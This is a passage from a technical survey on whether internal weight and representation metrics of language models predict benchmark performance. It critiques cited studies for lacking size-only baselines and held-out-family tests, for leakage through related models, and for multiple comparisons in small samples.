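Heavy tails were an empirical finding with little statistical theory behind them. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, try to supply the theory. They start from the Bayes free energy, a standard measure of how poorly a model accounts for its training data once one averages over all the weights it might have had. Lower is better. Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues show that the data drop out if the final layer fits the training targets exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so. Apart from terms that are equal for all models trained on the same data, what remains is

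F = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/λ).

Here W is the final weight matrix, m is the number of outputs, and λ sets how strongly the calculation favours small weights. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the first term penalises large weights. The log determinant is the sum of the eigenvalues' logarithms, so the second term penalises eigenvalues close to zero.

When λ is chosen to minimise F, the formula simplifies to 1.42 plus half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. Squaring the singular values from the earlier effective-rank example (4, 2, 1 and 1) gives eigenvalues of 16, 4, 1 and 1. Their arithmetic mean is 5.5 and their geometric mean is 2.83, so F is 1.42 + ½ ln(1.94), or 1.75. Four equal eigenvalues would give 1.42, the lowest possible value. With this choice of λ, F measures how even the eigenvalues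 are, as effective rank does, but it responds more strongly to small eigenvalues. Reducing the last singular value from 1 to 0.1 raises F from 1.75 to 2.30, while effective rank falls from 3.36 to 2.76.

A random matrix also has a fairly even spectrum, so an untrained model can have a low F. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict the theory to models that have already fitted their training data. When they trained an image classifier on shuffled labels, F did not separate the untrained network from the trained ones, although it tracked test loss closely after the network had memorised the labels. Language models usually don't reach that stage, so for them the formula is an empirical metric without a full derivation.

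The derivation also assumes that the final layer has fewer outputs than the model's width. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, which is far more than its width, so the determinant of WᵀW is zero. Wilson and colleagues therefore use WWᵀ and divide by the width instead of m. They warn that this version does not immediately allow comparisons between models of different width, but find that it correlates "surprisingly well" with quality.

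One study plots an internal metric against accuracy for two model families. Across six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and widths from 1,024 to 5,120, the Spearman correlation between the metric and LAMBADA accuracy is −0.66. Across six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, the correlation with MMLU-Pro accuracy is −0.77.

Width alone probably doesn't produce these correlations. For a random matrix, the half-logarithm in the simplified formula is about a quarter of the ratio of width to vocabulary size, or roughly 0.005 for the narrowest of the Pythia models and 0.026 for the widest. Wider random matrices therefore have a slightly higher F, whereas the more accurate models tend to have a lower F.

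Size acting through training is a much more serious alternative, and neither correlation is adjusted for it. If accuracy rises with each step in size, as it normally does within Pythia, then ranking the models by parameter count gives a correlation of 1.00, which no metric can exceed, compared with 0.66 for the free energy. With six models, a Spearman correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither of the two reported correlations does. These results are weak evidence of a correlation and no evidence that the measure adds information beyond size, although Wilson and colleagues describe them as strong evidence that it predicts quality.

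The study has better evidence on image classifiers, where F has a correlation of −0.71 with accuracy across many architectures. That figure excludes vision transformers and models with dropout before the final layer, neither of which showed the relation. In an older collection of classifiers, the correlation was −0.80 among DenseNets and −0.90 among ResNets, but +0.81 among VGG models, which use dropout. Pooling the three families gave +0.48, so anyone using low F as a sign of high accuracy would have tended to rank the less accurate models higher.

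A within-family result may hold only for the training recipe behind it. In the same data, the squared size of the weights had a correlation of −1.00 with accuracy among the older ResNets. Among the currently available versions, which developers have tuned more heavily without changing the architecture, the correlation is +0.50. A developer who updates the recipe therefore has to test the metric again.

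### Fitting family and size together

Testers don't have to choose between separate families and a pooled sample. A regression can include both levels, by giving each family its own starting level and adding terms for size and training tokens. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, provide a detailed version of this approach, though they do not use it to test internal metrics. They write a model's ability as

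ability = family effect + β₁ ln(s) + β₂ ln(t) + β₃ ln(s) ln(t),

where s is the number of parameters in billions and t is the number of training tokens in trillions. An S-shaped curve like the one Kearns fitted, with a floor at random guessing, converts ability into an expected benchmark score.

They fitted this to 285 models in 170 families, using 12 benchmarks and four abilities. Each ability is defined by one benchmark: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard for logic and language. Standard errors are in brackets.

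| Ability | Slope for ln(parameters) | Slope for ln(tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.774 (0.086) |
| Following instructions | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.324 (0.088) |
| Common sense | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.384 (0.076) |
| Logic and language | 0.656 (0.107) | 0.445 (0.154) |

A metric that reflects only the number of training tokens should therefore predict mathematics performance relatively well, and one that reflects only parameter count should do the same for common sense.

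The slopes also show how much a family's recipe matters. Cai and colleagues set the standard deviation of the family effects to 1. At one trillion training tokens, being one standard deviation above the average family in common sense is equivalent to having about 3.3 times as many parameters (e^(1/0.840) ≈ 3.3). In mathematics, it is equivalent to having about ten times as many. A metric that only distinguishes families could therefore greatly improve a prediction based on size alone, and weight spectra can contain traces of a model's origin.

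A researcher can test an internal metric in this framework by splitting it into the family's average value and each model's deviation from that average, then entering both in the regression alongside size and tokens. The coefficient on the deviation describes differences within families, and the one on the average describes differences between them. In the example of families A and B, before adjusting for size, a metric 0.1 higher goes with 10 more points within a family but 2.5 fewer points between family averages. A single line fitted to all the models would give 0.7 fewer points, which matches neither result.

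Adding model size to the regression then shows whether the family data can separate its effect from the metric's. If the metric and log parameter count correlate at 0.95 within families, the standard error of the metric's coefficient is 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and a study needs about ten times as many models to reach the same precision. Most families are far too small for that. The most useful models to add are those that weaken this correlation, such as two models of equal size trained with different data or settings.

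Some features of the framework need care in this use:

- Cai and colleagues count a fine-tuned version as a separate family, so Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct have separate family effects. This keeps post-training out of the size slopes. But the two share their pretraining, so 170 families overstates the number of independent recipes.
- The average family has only 1.7 models. A family with one model has no deviation from its own average and provides no information about the metric within families.
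- The framework treats family effects as unrelated to size and tokens. If the best developers also train the largest models, the size slopes absorb part of their skill. Including each family's average size and token count as extra terms largely removes this problem.
- All families share the same slopes. Ruan and colleagues let the slope on compute vary by family, which is more realistic but requires several models per family. Cai and colleagues leave this to future work.

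The framework predicted the scores of larger models well when it had already used smaller models from the same family. Nearly all of its 95% intervals for models such as Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B contained the true score. This supports using family and size terms together as a baseline for within-family tests, but not yet for tests on families with no evaluated members.

### Relations that change with model size

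A shared slope also assumes that the metric means the same thing in small and large models. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) describes a metric for which this assumption seems to fail. The metric tests how closely the distances between hidden states line up with the directions that the unembedding matrix uses to predict tokens, compared with random sets of the same number of directions.

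Xu measured alignment in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. All showed more alignment than chance at intermediate layers. At late layers, alignment declined during training in models up to 1,024 wide, even as loss kept improving, but it persisted in models at least 2,048 wide. Someone who studied only the small models would conclude that alignment falls as prediction improves, which does not hold for the larger ones. Xu attributes the decline to a few dominant directions that drift away from those used for prediction. Removing the dominant directions restored the alignment.

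The location of the change is uncertain because Pythia has no model between 1,024 and 2,048 wide. Its parameter count also jumps from 410 million to 1 billion over the same gap. Pythia's developers trained every size on about 300 billion tokens, which is over 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 43 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The small models may therefore have lost alignment because they trained for so long relative to their size. Comparing checkpoints at equal tokens per parameter would help separate these explanations.

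The claim about size is also provisional. In November Xu replaced the paper with *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), whose abstract no longer includes it. Xu changed the final hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These changes altered the loss several times as much as random changes of the same length, because likely next tokens differ along those directions. The result holds on average in all ten models tested, which range from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. It is a problem for metrics such as α, which describe only the largest eigenvalues, and it means that the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how much its direction matters.

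The stage of training can also reverse the relation between a metric and capability. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reports that effective rank in OLMo and Pythia models collapses early in training, then expands substantially, and then compresses. Loss generally falls throughout, so lower effective rank goes with lower loss during the collapse and compression but with higher loss during the expansion. Models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens may be in different phases.

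Wilson and colleagues computed the free energy from attention weights at successive checkpoints of two Pythia models. It tracked quality very well at every layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but at most layers of the 12-billion-parameter model the relation was strong and reversed.

Averaging can also hide an effect of size on the metric itself. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along a branching tree. Size had little effect when results were pooled over models and types of text. But among models specialised in mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter version's token distances were less tree-like on every type of text, and other comparisons showed the opposite effect. The paper recommends reporting size together with family, type of text and layer.

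A researcher can test whether the relationship between a metric and capability changes with model size by adding the product of the metric and log parameter count to the regression. If the coefficient on this product is clearly different from zero, the metric's slope depends on size. The test requires several models at each size that differ in the metric, which published families rarely include. Without such models, a tester who has calibrated a metric on models below a billion parameters has little basis for applying it to a model a hundred times larger.

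## Testing on unseen families against a size-only baseline

The relation between an internal metric and benchmark scores can depend on the training recipe, so a metric that predicts scores in the families a researcher has studied may fail on the next one. To check for this, the researcher can run a held-out-family test, which fits the relation on some families and then predicts the scores of a family left out of the fit. Size also predicts scores in new families, so a metric that merely encodes size can pass this test. The prediction errors are therefore hard to interpret without a size-only baseline, which is the same prediction made from parameter count, or from all known scale variables, without the metric.

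### The procedure

1. Group the models by ancestry. A family contains the base models that share a recipe and everything derived from them, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions. (Merging combines the weights of several models.) A model merged from two families has to stay out of the fit whenever either family does.
2. Set one whole family aside.
3. Fit three predictions to the remaining models: one from scale, one from the metric and one from both. Choose the layer, the normalisation and the shape of the curve at this stage, using only these models.
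4. Predict the scores of the family set aside, and save the predictions before looking at its scores.
5. Repeat until every family has had its turn, then report the same error figures for all three predictions.

A model's name is not a reliable guide to which model it descends from. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) lists the parents of more than a hundred models. Two of them, tigerbot-7b-base and tigerbot-7b-base-v1, come from the same developer, but the first descends from Llama 2 and the second from BLOOM. The Dolly models descend from Pythia, though their name doesn't show it. Models distilled from the same teacher are more loosely related, so a cautious tester would repeat the analysis with them grouped together.

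Saving the predictions first prevents a tester from adjusting the method after seeing the results. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026), a study of how models respond to further training, describes a strict version of this safeguard. The method trains on two model families and tests on a third, using cross-validation inside the training data to choose its settings. Before opening the third family's results, the program stores the predictions along with hashes, digital fingerprints that would expose any later change. The study also compares each method with a prediction based on the model's current capability.

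Errors are best averaged within each family first and then across families, because otherwise the developer with the most models dominates the result. The rank correlation within each held-out family is also worth reporting, because predictions can rank a family's models perfectly and still be several points too low for nearly all of them.

### Size carries over to new families

The list by Yax and colleagues includes enough HellaSwag scores to try a size-only baseline by hand. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages. A straight line fitted to the scores of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, rises by 20.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. The table applies this line to OPT, a family that was not used in the fit and comes from a different developer.

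| OPT model | Predicted from size | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| 350M | 39.9 | 36.7 |
| 1.3B | 51.5 | 54.5 |
| 2.7B | 57.9 | 61.4 |
| 6.7B | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| 13B | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| 30B | 79.1 | 74.0 |
| 66B | 86.1 | 76.2 |

Parameter count alone predicts the scores with an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 17.4 for guessing Pythia's average score every time. A paper could therefore report the same improvement for an internal metric on an unseen family, and sound convincing, even if the metric only tracked model size.

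A model's hidden-state width alone would pass a test on an unseen family. Six of the OPT models have the same width as a Pythia model, and predicting each one's score from its Pythia counterpart gives an average error of about 2 points. Any metric that depends on width in the same way in both families could predict the scores just as accurately.

The same line does worse on Qwen1.5, with an average error of 7.2 points across seven sizes. It ranks the models correctly but predicts too low a score for all except the largest. Qwen1.5 was trained on trillions of tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion, which probably explains part of the error. Diff-eRank's apparent advantage over parameter count came from a similar difference in data, so the baseline should include training token counts wherever developers publish them.

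The size-only baseline should also be able to curve. The straight line overshoots OPT-66B by nearly 10 points because it keeps rising while the scores level off. A metric that also levels off among larger models, as Diff-eRank did, could correct this error even if it were an exact function of size. Fitting a curve to size removes that advantage.

Li's results on obscure factual questions suggest that the link between size and scores extends well beyond two families. Li removed each of the 93 open-weight models in turn, refitted the line to the others and predicted the missing model's parameter count from its accuracy. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. This is a weaker test than leaving out whole families, because other models from the missing model's family stayed in the fit.

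### Redundant, useful and misleading metrics

The next table uses invented numbers for three metrics tested on the same models. Each figure is an average error in benchmark points. The first three rows come from tests on whole families left out of the fit. The last two come from random splits, so models from the same family can be in both the fitting and test sets.

| Prediction | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
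|---|---|---|---|
| Size only, new families | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Metric only, new families | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Size and metric, new families | 6.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Size only, random split | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Size and metric, random split | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

Metric A is redundant once model size is known. If guessing the average score would miss by 12 points, predicting from A alone nearly halves that error in families it was not fitted to, but A and size together predict no better than size alone. A reader could not see that A is redundant without the first row of the table.

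Metric B alone predicts worse than size, but adding it to size reduces the error by a fifth, from 6.0 to 4.8 points. The tester should still look at each family separately. The 1.2-point gain could be the average of changes of −2.1, −1.6, −1.5, −1.3 and +0.5 in five families, or it could come almost entirely from one family where the size-only prediction was unusually bad. The first pattern gives much more reason to expect a gain in a sixth family.

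Metric C has the best result in the random split, so someone who ran only that test would choose it over B. But it makes predictions for new families worse. Its relation to scores might reverse between training recipes, or it might mainly indicate which family a model belongs to.

A metric that predicts better than size may still not be enough if the evaluator has a better alternative, such as running part of the benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicts full benchmark scores from a tenth of the questions. With whole families left out of the fit, its best method had an average error of about 1.5 points, compared with 4.8 for B. The held-out groups follow the leaderboard's family names, such as "meta-llama" and "ibm-granite", which look like the names of the accounts that uploaded the models. Fine-tuned versions uploaded by other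 accounts may therefore have stayed in the fit and made the task somewhat easier.

### Leakage through relatives

On public leaderboards, the scores of a model's relatives are often enough to estimate its own. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) studied 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, about 60% of them fine-tuned or merged from others. For 200 test models, they predicted each model's result on a question by averaging its close relatives' results on that question. The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.523 with the actual scores, compared with 0.256 for a neural network that used architecture, parameter count and whether the model was fine-tuned or merged.

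Related models are clearly informative, but the gap probably overstates their advantage over size. The network's correlation on BIG-Bench Hard was 0.272, while Kearns's curves, which used parameter count alone, reached about 0.72 and 0.35 on two of the benchmark's subtasks. A simpler size-only baseline might therefore have done better than the network. Researchers who want their metric to beat the baseline have little incentive to fit it well, so readers should check how they did so.

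An internal metric can use related models without any record of ancestry if it can identify them from their weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a metric that identifies related models very well in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*. They compute the heavy-tail exponent α for each of seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer, and the resulting grid of numbers is the model's signature. To compare two models, they use a rank correlation to measure how similarly α rises and falls through the layers for each kind of matrix, then average the seven correlations.

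Fine-tuning hardly changes the signature. Six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original, compared with 0.60 to 0.92 for six unrelated models of about the same size. Zhang and colleagues then took 128 models derived from eight base models and matched each to the base model with the most similar signature, which was correct for 126 of them (98.4%). The few errors were mostly between closely related base models, such as two versions of Mistral 7B.

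In a separate experiment, they used the signature to predict benchmark scores for 499 leaderboard models with 19 million to 70 billion parameters. They randomly split the models into 249 for reference and 250 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. They predicted each test model's score by averaging the scores of the three reference models with the nearest signatures, giving closer ones more weight. The average error was 1.95 points on MMLU, where scores ranged from 23.0 to 70.7. It was 2.27 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, 3.25 on HellaSwag, and 2.99 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

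Much of this accuracy could come from closely related models. Suppose the collection contains ten versions of one base model. When one of them is in the test half, each of the other nine has an even chance of being in the reference half, so at least three will be there in about 91% of splits. Their signatures will usually be the nearest to the test model's. The weights are roughly the inverse of one minus the similarity, so a related model with a similarity of 0.99 counts about 30 times as much as an unrelated one with 0.70. The prediction would then be little more than the average score of three related models. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the nearest neighbours were related to the test model.

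The scores listed by Yax and colleagues indicate roughly how accurate sibling averages can be. Six versions of Llama 2 13B have MMLU scores between 54.3 and 56.7. Predicting each from the average of the other five gives an average error of 0.8 points, without any internal metric. For six versions of the original Llama 13B, the error is 1.4 points. For five versions of Llama 2 7B, it is 4.7 points because their scores range from 43.7 to 56.3. Sibling averages alone might achieve an overall error of 1.95, depending on how many of the 499 models are lightly modified copies.

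Size may also have affected the results through the way models were compared. The similarity measure compares two models layer by layer, so it applies directly only to models with the same number of layers. Llama's 7-billion-parameter models have 32 layers and its 13-billion-parameter models have 40. If the search considered only models of equal depth, most neighbours would also have been similar in size. The paper describes a way to match models of different depths, but demonstrates it on separate examples.

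Zhang and colleagues also report a within-family test, which is the best evidence that the signature does more than identify a base model. They took fine-tuned versions of Llama 13B and Llama 2 13B that scored more than five points above their base model, and checked whether the predictions ranked them correctly on four benchmarks. Seven of the eight rank correlations were statistically significant, the exception being MMLU in the Llama 2 family (p = 0.83). Parameter count cannot explain these results because it is the same for every model in a family.

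However, the paper's table appears to give only p-values for this test, so the strength of the correlations is unknown. Smaller groups of related models could also explain the result. Within the Llama 2 lineage, Zhang and colleagues found separate clusters for different kinds of further training, so a model's nearest neighbours may be earlier releases from the same fine-tuning project. Their average error in predicting MMLU scores among the Llama 13B models was 1.55 points, close to the 1.4 points from simply averaging sibling models' scores in the other list, although the samples differ.

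The paper compares its method with two others that summarise how models process or respond to prompts. Their errors on MMLU were 3.14 and 6.78 points, both larger than the signature's. The paper doesn't predict scores from parameter count or test the method on a held-out family. Its results show that the signature could give a repository a quick estimate for a new version of a known model, where recognising related models helps, but not that it can predict the scores of a model with a new recipe. To test that, researchers could hold out each base model with all its descendants and compare the signature's errors with those of a size-only baseline.

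Excluding fine-tuned models reduces leakage but may not remove it. When Liu and colleagues compared scale with other design choices, they included only base models trained from scratch, but counted models trained on deduplicated data (with repeated documents removed) as separate models. Pythia models come in both versions, so a random split could put one version in the training set and a nearly identical one in the test set. Splitting by family would keep them together.

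### A test that leaves out whole families

Yax and colleagues rightly tested their metric on held-out model families, because scores within a family are highly correlated. The metric measures how similarly two models continue the same text. They give each model 128 openings taken from mathematical text or computer code, sample 32 continuations of each, and compare the first four characters. They then summarise each model's similarities to the others in 15 numbers and use these to predict its benchmark scores.

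Across six benchmarks and both kinds of text, the predictions for held-out families had an average correlation of 0.68 with the actual scores and explained about 48% of the variance. To check that the metric did more than separate strong families from weak ones, the researchers also calculated correlations within each family, which averaged 0.64.

That check rules out one confounder but doesn't control for model size. Large models may continue text more like other large models do, so similarity may partly reflect parameter count. In both Pythia and OPT, parameter count ranks the models perfectly on HellaSwag. The main results include no size-only prediction, although the paper lists the parameter counts needed to make one. The list also divides Llama into four families by version and size. If the researchers held these out one at a time, the fit still included closely related Llama models.

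### Holding out tasks instead of families

A more recent paper, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a metric transfers to new benchmarks. The researchers give a model a problem and a worked solution, then record the probabilities it assigns to each next token of that solution, so the model never has to solve the problem itself. The solutions come from three strong open-weight models, and the researchers keep the wrong ones.

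They compute ten basic quantities from the probabilities, including entropy and how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five guesses. They average each quantity in eight ways, some of which emphasise rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain. This gives 80 metrics from one pass through the text.

The metrics were tested on 18 reasoning models from six base families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and on six difficult benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual model rankings.

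| Predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge, a weighted loss on the worked solutions | 0.33 |
| One metric | 0.54 |
| Three metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 metrics combined | 0.81 |

In the test that Patel and colleagues call cross-family model selection, they held out tasks rather than model families. They fitted the combination on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, for all 15 possible pairs. Each time, they fitted it on a random 60% of the models, about 11 of the 18, and scored the ranking on all 18. Most of the tested models had therefore been used in the fitting, with their scores on other benchmarks, and many of the rest were from the same families as models that had. Models that do well on one reasoning benchmark tend to do well on others, so the correlation of 0.81 is little evidence of how well the combination would rank models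 from an unfamiliar family.

The ranking experiment has no baseline from parameter count or compute. The models differ in size by a factor of more than 100, and six of them are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so size alone might rank them fairly well. The weak result for loss suggests it would not, but heavy post-training may have weakened the link between loss and size in these models. Ranking all 18 models by parameter count would settle the question.

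The choice of solutions may also favour one family. Nine of the 18 models are Qwen3 models or derived from them, and one of the three models that wrote the solutions is Qwen3-Next-80B. Models may assign higher probabilities to text written by a related model, regardless of their ability. Recomputing the metrics with only the other two models' solutions would show how much this affects them.

Another experiment does use compute as a baseline, in a single training run of OLMo-3-7B. The researchers fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into training. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points using their metrics, 5.9 using loss and 5.5 using compute. Their metrics gave the smallest error on five benchmarks, loss on three and compute on two. This is a proper comparison with scale, but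 only for one model at one size.

The paper's best evidence that its metrics capture more than model size comes from a test comparing training datasets. The test uses 25 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different collection of text. Patel and colleagues computed their metrics on much smaller models trained on the same collections, and used them to predict which of two collections would produce the better large model. The best metric was right for more than 85% of pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the large models. The large models are all the same size, so parameter count cannot explain their ranking. The success rate may be slightly too high, because this metric was the best of many.

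Converting the ranking experiment into a held-out-family test would be straightforward, but the experiment has few families. Leaving out Qwen3 and its descendants removes half the models. The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 groups contain only models distilled from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so they should probably be left out together. OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 have one model each, so leaving out either gives a prediction error but no ranking within the family.

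## Counting the models and the metrics tried

A held-out-family test needs several families, but many studies of internal metrics have fewer than ten models. With so few models, a high correlation can easily arise by chance, especially if the researchers tried several metrics and reported the best one.

### What five models can show

Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, all equally likely if a metric is unrelated to capability. One order matches the ranking by score exactly, giving a Spearman correlation of 1, and four others swap one pair of neighbours, giving 0.9. The reverses of these five orders give −1 or −0.9. A correlation of at least 0.9 in absolute value therefore arises by chance in 10 of 120 orders, or 8.3% of the time.

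A researcher who tries ten unrelated metrics on the same five models has a 58% chance (1 − 0.917¹⁰) that at least one reaches a rank correlation of 0.9 with capability, positive or negative, and a 15% chance that at least one ranks the models in exact or reverse order of capability.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Even a perfect ranking of five models has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, so no ranking of five models can stay significant at the 0.05 level after correction for more than three metrics. With six models the limit is 18 metrics.

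Real metrics overlap, which lowers the 58%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulates six overlapping tests with no real effect to detect. At least one test was significant in 19.2% of runs, compared with 26.5% for independent tests. A shuffle test like the one for layer searches accounts for the overlap, as long as it repeats the whole search for the best metric each time it shuffles the scores among the models.

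*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem by running 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights and correlating many features of its activations with whether each review is positive. Some correlations are nominally significant, although the model has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests.

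### How many models a partial correlation needs

For a test that controls for k variables, the approximate number of models needed is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / artanh(r))² + 3 + k,

where r is the partial correlation the researcher hopes to detect and artanh(r) is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). At the 5% significance level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists) z₂ is 0.84. The table uses two controls, such as log parameters and log training tokens. Its last column applies the Bonferroni correction for ten metrics, which raises z₁ to 2.81.

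| True partial correlation | Models needed, one metric | Models needed, ten metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 196 | 329 |
| 0.3 | 87 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 49 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 23 |

By this formula, the 108 small models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained were enough to detect a partial correlation of about 0.27. The 18 models at each size were enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.7 or stronger, so the weak results within sizes are little evidence for or against a correlation.

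Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With ten models, a plain correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.3, every significant positive result will be more than twice the true value.

### Relatives count for less

The formula treats every model as independent evidence, but models in the same family tend to score above or below the size-only prediction together. Cameron and Miller (2015) warn in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* that ordinary standard errors can greatly overstate precision in such cases.

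A rough correction divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between family members' deviations from the prediction. For 40 models in eight families of five, with ρ at 0.6, the divisor is 3.4, so they provide about as much information as 12 independent models. With two controls, a study of 40 independent models would have 80% power to detect a partial correlation of 0.44, while a study of 12 would have the same power only if the correlation were at least 0.79.

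Adding more models from the same families hardly helps. Doubling each family to ten models raises the effective number of models from 11.8 to 12.5, whereas doubling the number of families raises it to 23.5.

This calculation assumes that the metric has the same value throughout each family. If it varies within families, the effective sample size shrinks less, because ρ is multiplied by the metric's own within-family correlation. If that correlation is also 0.6, the 40 models count as about 16.

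The right value of ρ depends on the task. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares the mistakes of 17 models that answer questions about images. Their accuracy patterns correlate at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across families, and the paper concludes that the 17 have the statistical power of fewer than about three independent voters. That figure is too low for testing a metric, because questions that are hard for every model lower all the scores together and don't affect the comparison between models. Removing the shared 0.53 leaves a family correlation of about 0.3, at which the 40 models would count as 18 independent ones. For tasks that ask for rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that errors are strongly correlated between models in general, with no clear difference between models from the same family and models from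 different families.

### A statistic chosen for each group

All of these problems affect a recent study of 116 models, *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026). Bae, Yoo and colleagues try to predict from a model's weights how much accuracy it will lose when the data change. They train a simple classifier on the model's representations of one dataset, test it on another, and record the drop in accuracy. The drop measures robustness, not general capability, and a weak model can have a small drop because it has little accuracy to lose.

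The researchers divide the models by architecture and training method into 15 groups of 5 to 16, and select one weight statistic for each group. The selected statistics have a mean absolute correlation of 0.824 with the accuracy drop, compared with 0.686 for log parameter count. But in six groups, log parameter count correlates at least as strongly as the selected statistic.

| Group | Models | Selected statistic | Log parameter count |
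|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-type image models | 6 | 0.750 | 0.865 |
| Supervised vision transformers | 7 | 0.714 | 0.950 |
| Convolutional image models | 7 | 0.829 | 0.918 |
| Mamba language models | 5 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Mamba-2 language models | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RWKV language models | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper counts only two of these six as defeats. It treats ties as wins, and it rejects size as a predictor in the first two groups because larger models lost less accuracy, whereas the theory predicted they would lose more. But an evaluator could learn the direction of the relationship between size and accuracy loss from the same models, just as the researchers used the accuracy drops to choose their statistic.

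Choosing from many weight statistics in each group gives them an advantage over size, which was measured the same way throughout. Using one weight statistic in every group would be fairer. The best of the nine in the paper's comparison averages 0.724, and six of the nine do worse than parameter count. Some of these averages are approximate because they come from earlier lists of models, but most of the advantage over size seems to come from choosing a statistic for each group.

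For its "leave-one-out" correlations, the paper removes each model in turn, recalculates the correlation among the others, and takes the median. This does not test the metric on unseen models. With five models, as in four of the groups, 34 of the 120 possible orders give a median of at least 0.8 in absolute value, while only 16 give an ordinary correlation that high. The best of ten unrelated statistics would reach a median of 0.8 about 96% of the time. For the two five-model groups with perfect rankings, the paper reports a two-sided p-value of 0.008, but the correct figure is 0.017. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that their p-values do not correct for the choice of statistic and direction.

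The researchers also removed four models for breaking the pattern in their groups. Removing even one such model can greatly change a correlation. Suppose seven of eight models rank in the same order on the metric and the score, and the eighth has the lowest metric but the highest score. The Spearman correlation is 0.33 with all eight models and 1.00 without the eighth. The researchers also left out a group of five DNA models because its correlation of 0.700 was not significant, although they kept two other groups with non-significant results.

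The results for the protein models show how much the list can matter. Average stable rank, which is related to effective rank, has a correlation of +0.750 with the accuracy drop on an earlier list and −0.891 on the final one, although it appears to be the same statistic in both cases.

In a separate experiment on language models, the researchers simplified the representations directly. This reduced the drop in accuracy between the original data and new data by 24%, while keeping 87.5% of the accuracy on the original data. A smaller drop does not necessarily mean better performance on new data. For example, a model that first scored 80% on the original data and 50% on the new data would then score 70% and 47.2%.

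### Predictions logged before the test

Bae and colleagues address the concern about selection by making predictions for new model families. They recorded each family's group, statistic and expected direction before evaluating it, and all three completed tests matched the predicted direction. Predictions recorded in advance are much better evidence, but three correct directions would occur by chance one time in eight.

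Two of the tests compare only two models each, one pair trained on proteins and the other on DNA. The larger model was more robust in both pairs, so guessing that larger models are more robust would also have been right both times. The larger protein model had also been labelled fragile in the log, but it turned out to be the most robust in its group.

The third test is more impressive. Across 11 models of electrical brain recordings, the chosen statistic correlated at 0.822 with the accuracy drop, which is unlikely to be luck if the researchers really fixed the statistic in advance. The paper states that the statistic came from the locked list, but it is unclear how, since none of the 15 groups uses it. The 11 models also appear to exclude LUNA-base, which the paper describes as an exception to the predicted direction.

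The paper gives no size-only baseline for this test. In the LUNA family, the accuracy drop rises from 0.090 in the base model to 0.139 in the large one and 0.213 in the huge one, but the statistic and model size both rise at each step too. A public, time-stamped log with a prediction from size alongside each prediction from the weights would have made the test much more convincing.

### A screen that counts its tests

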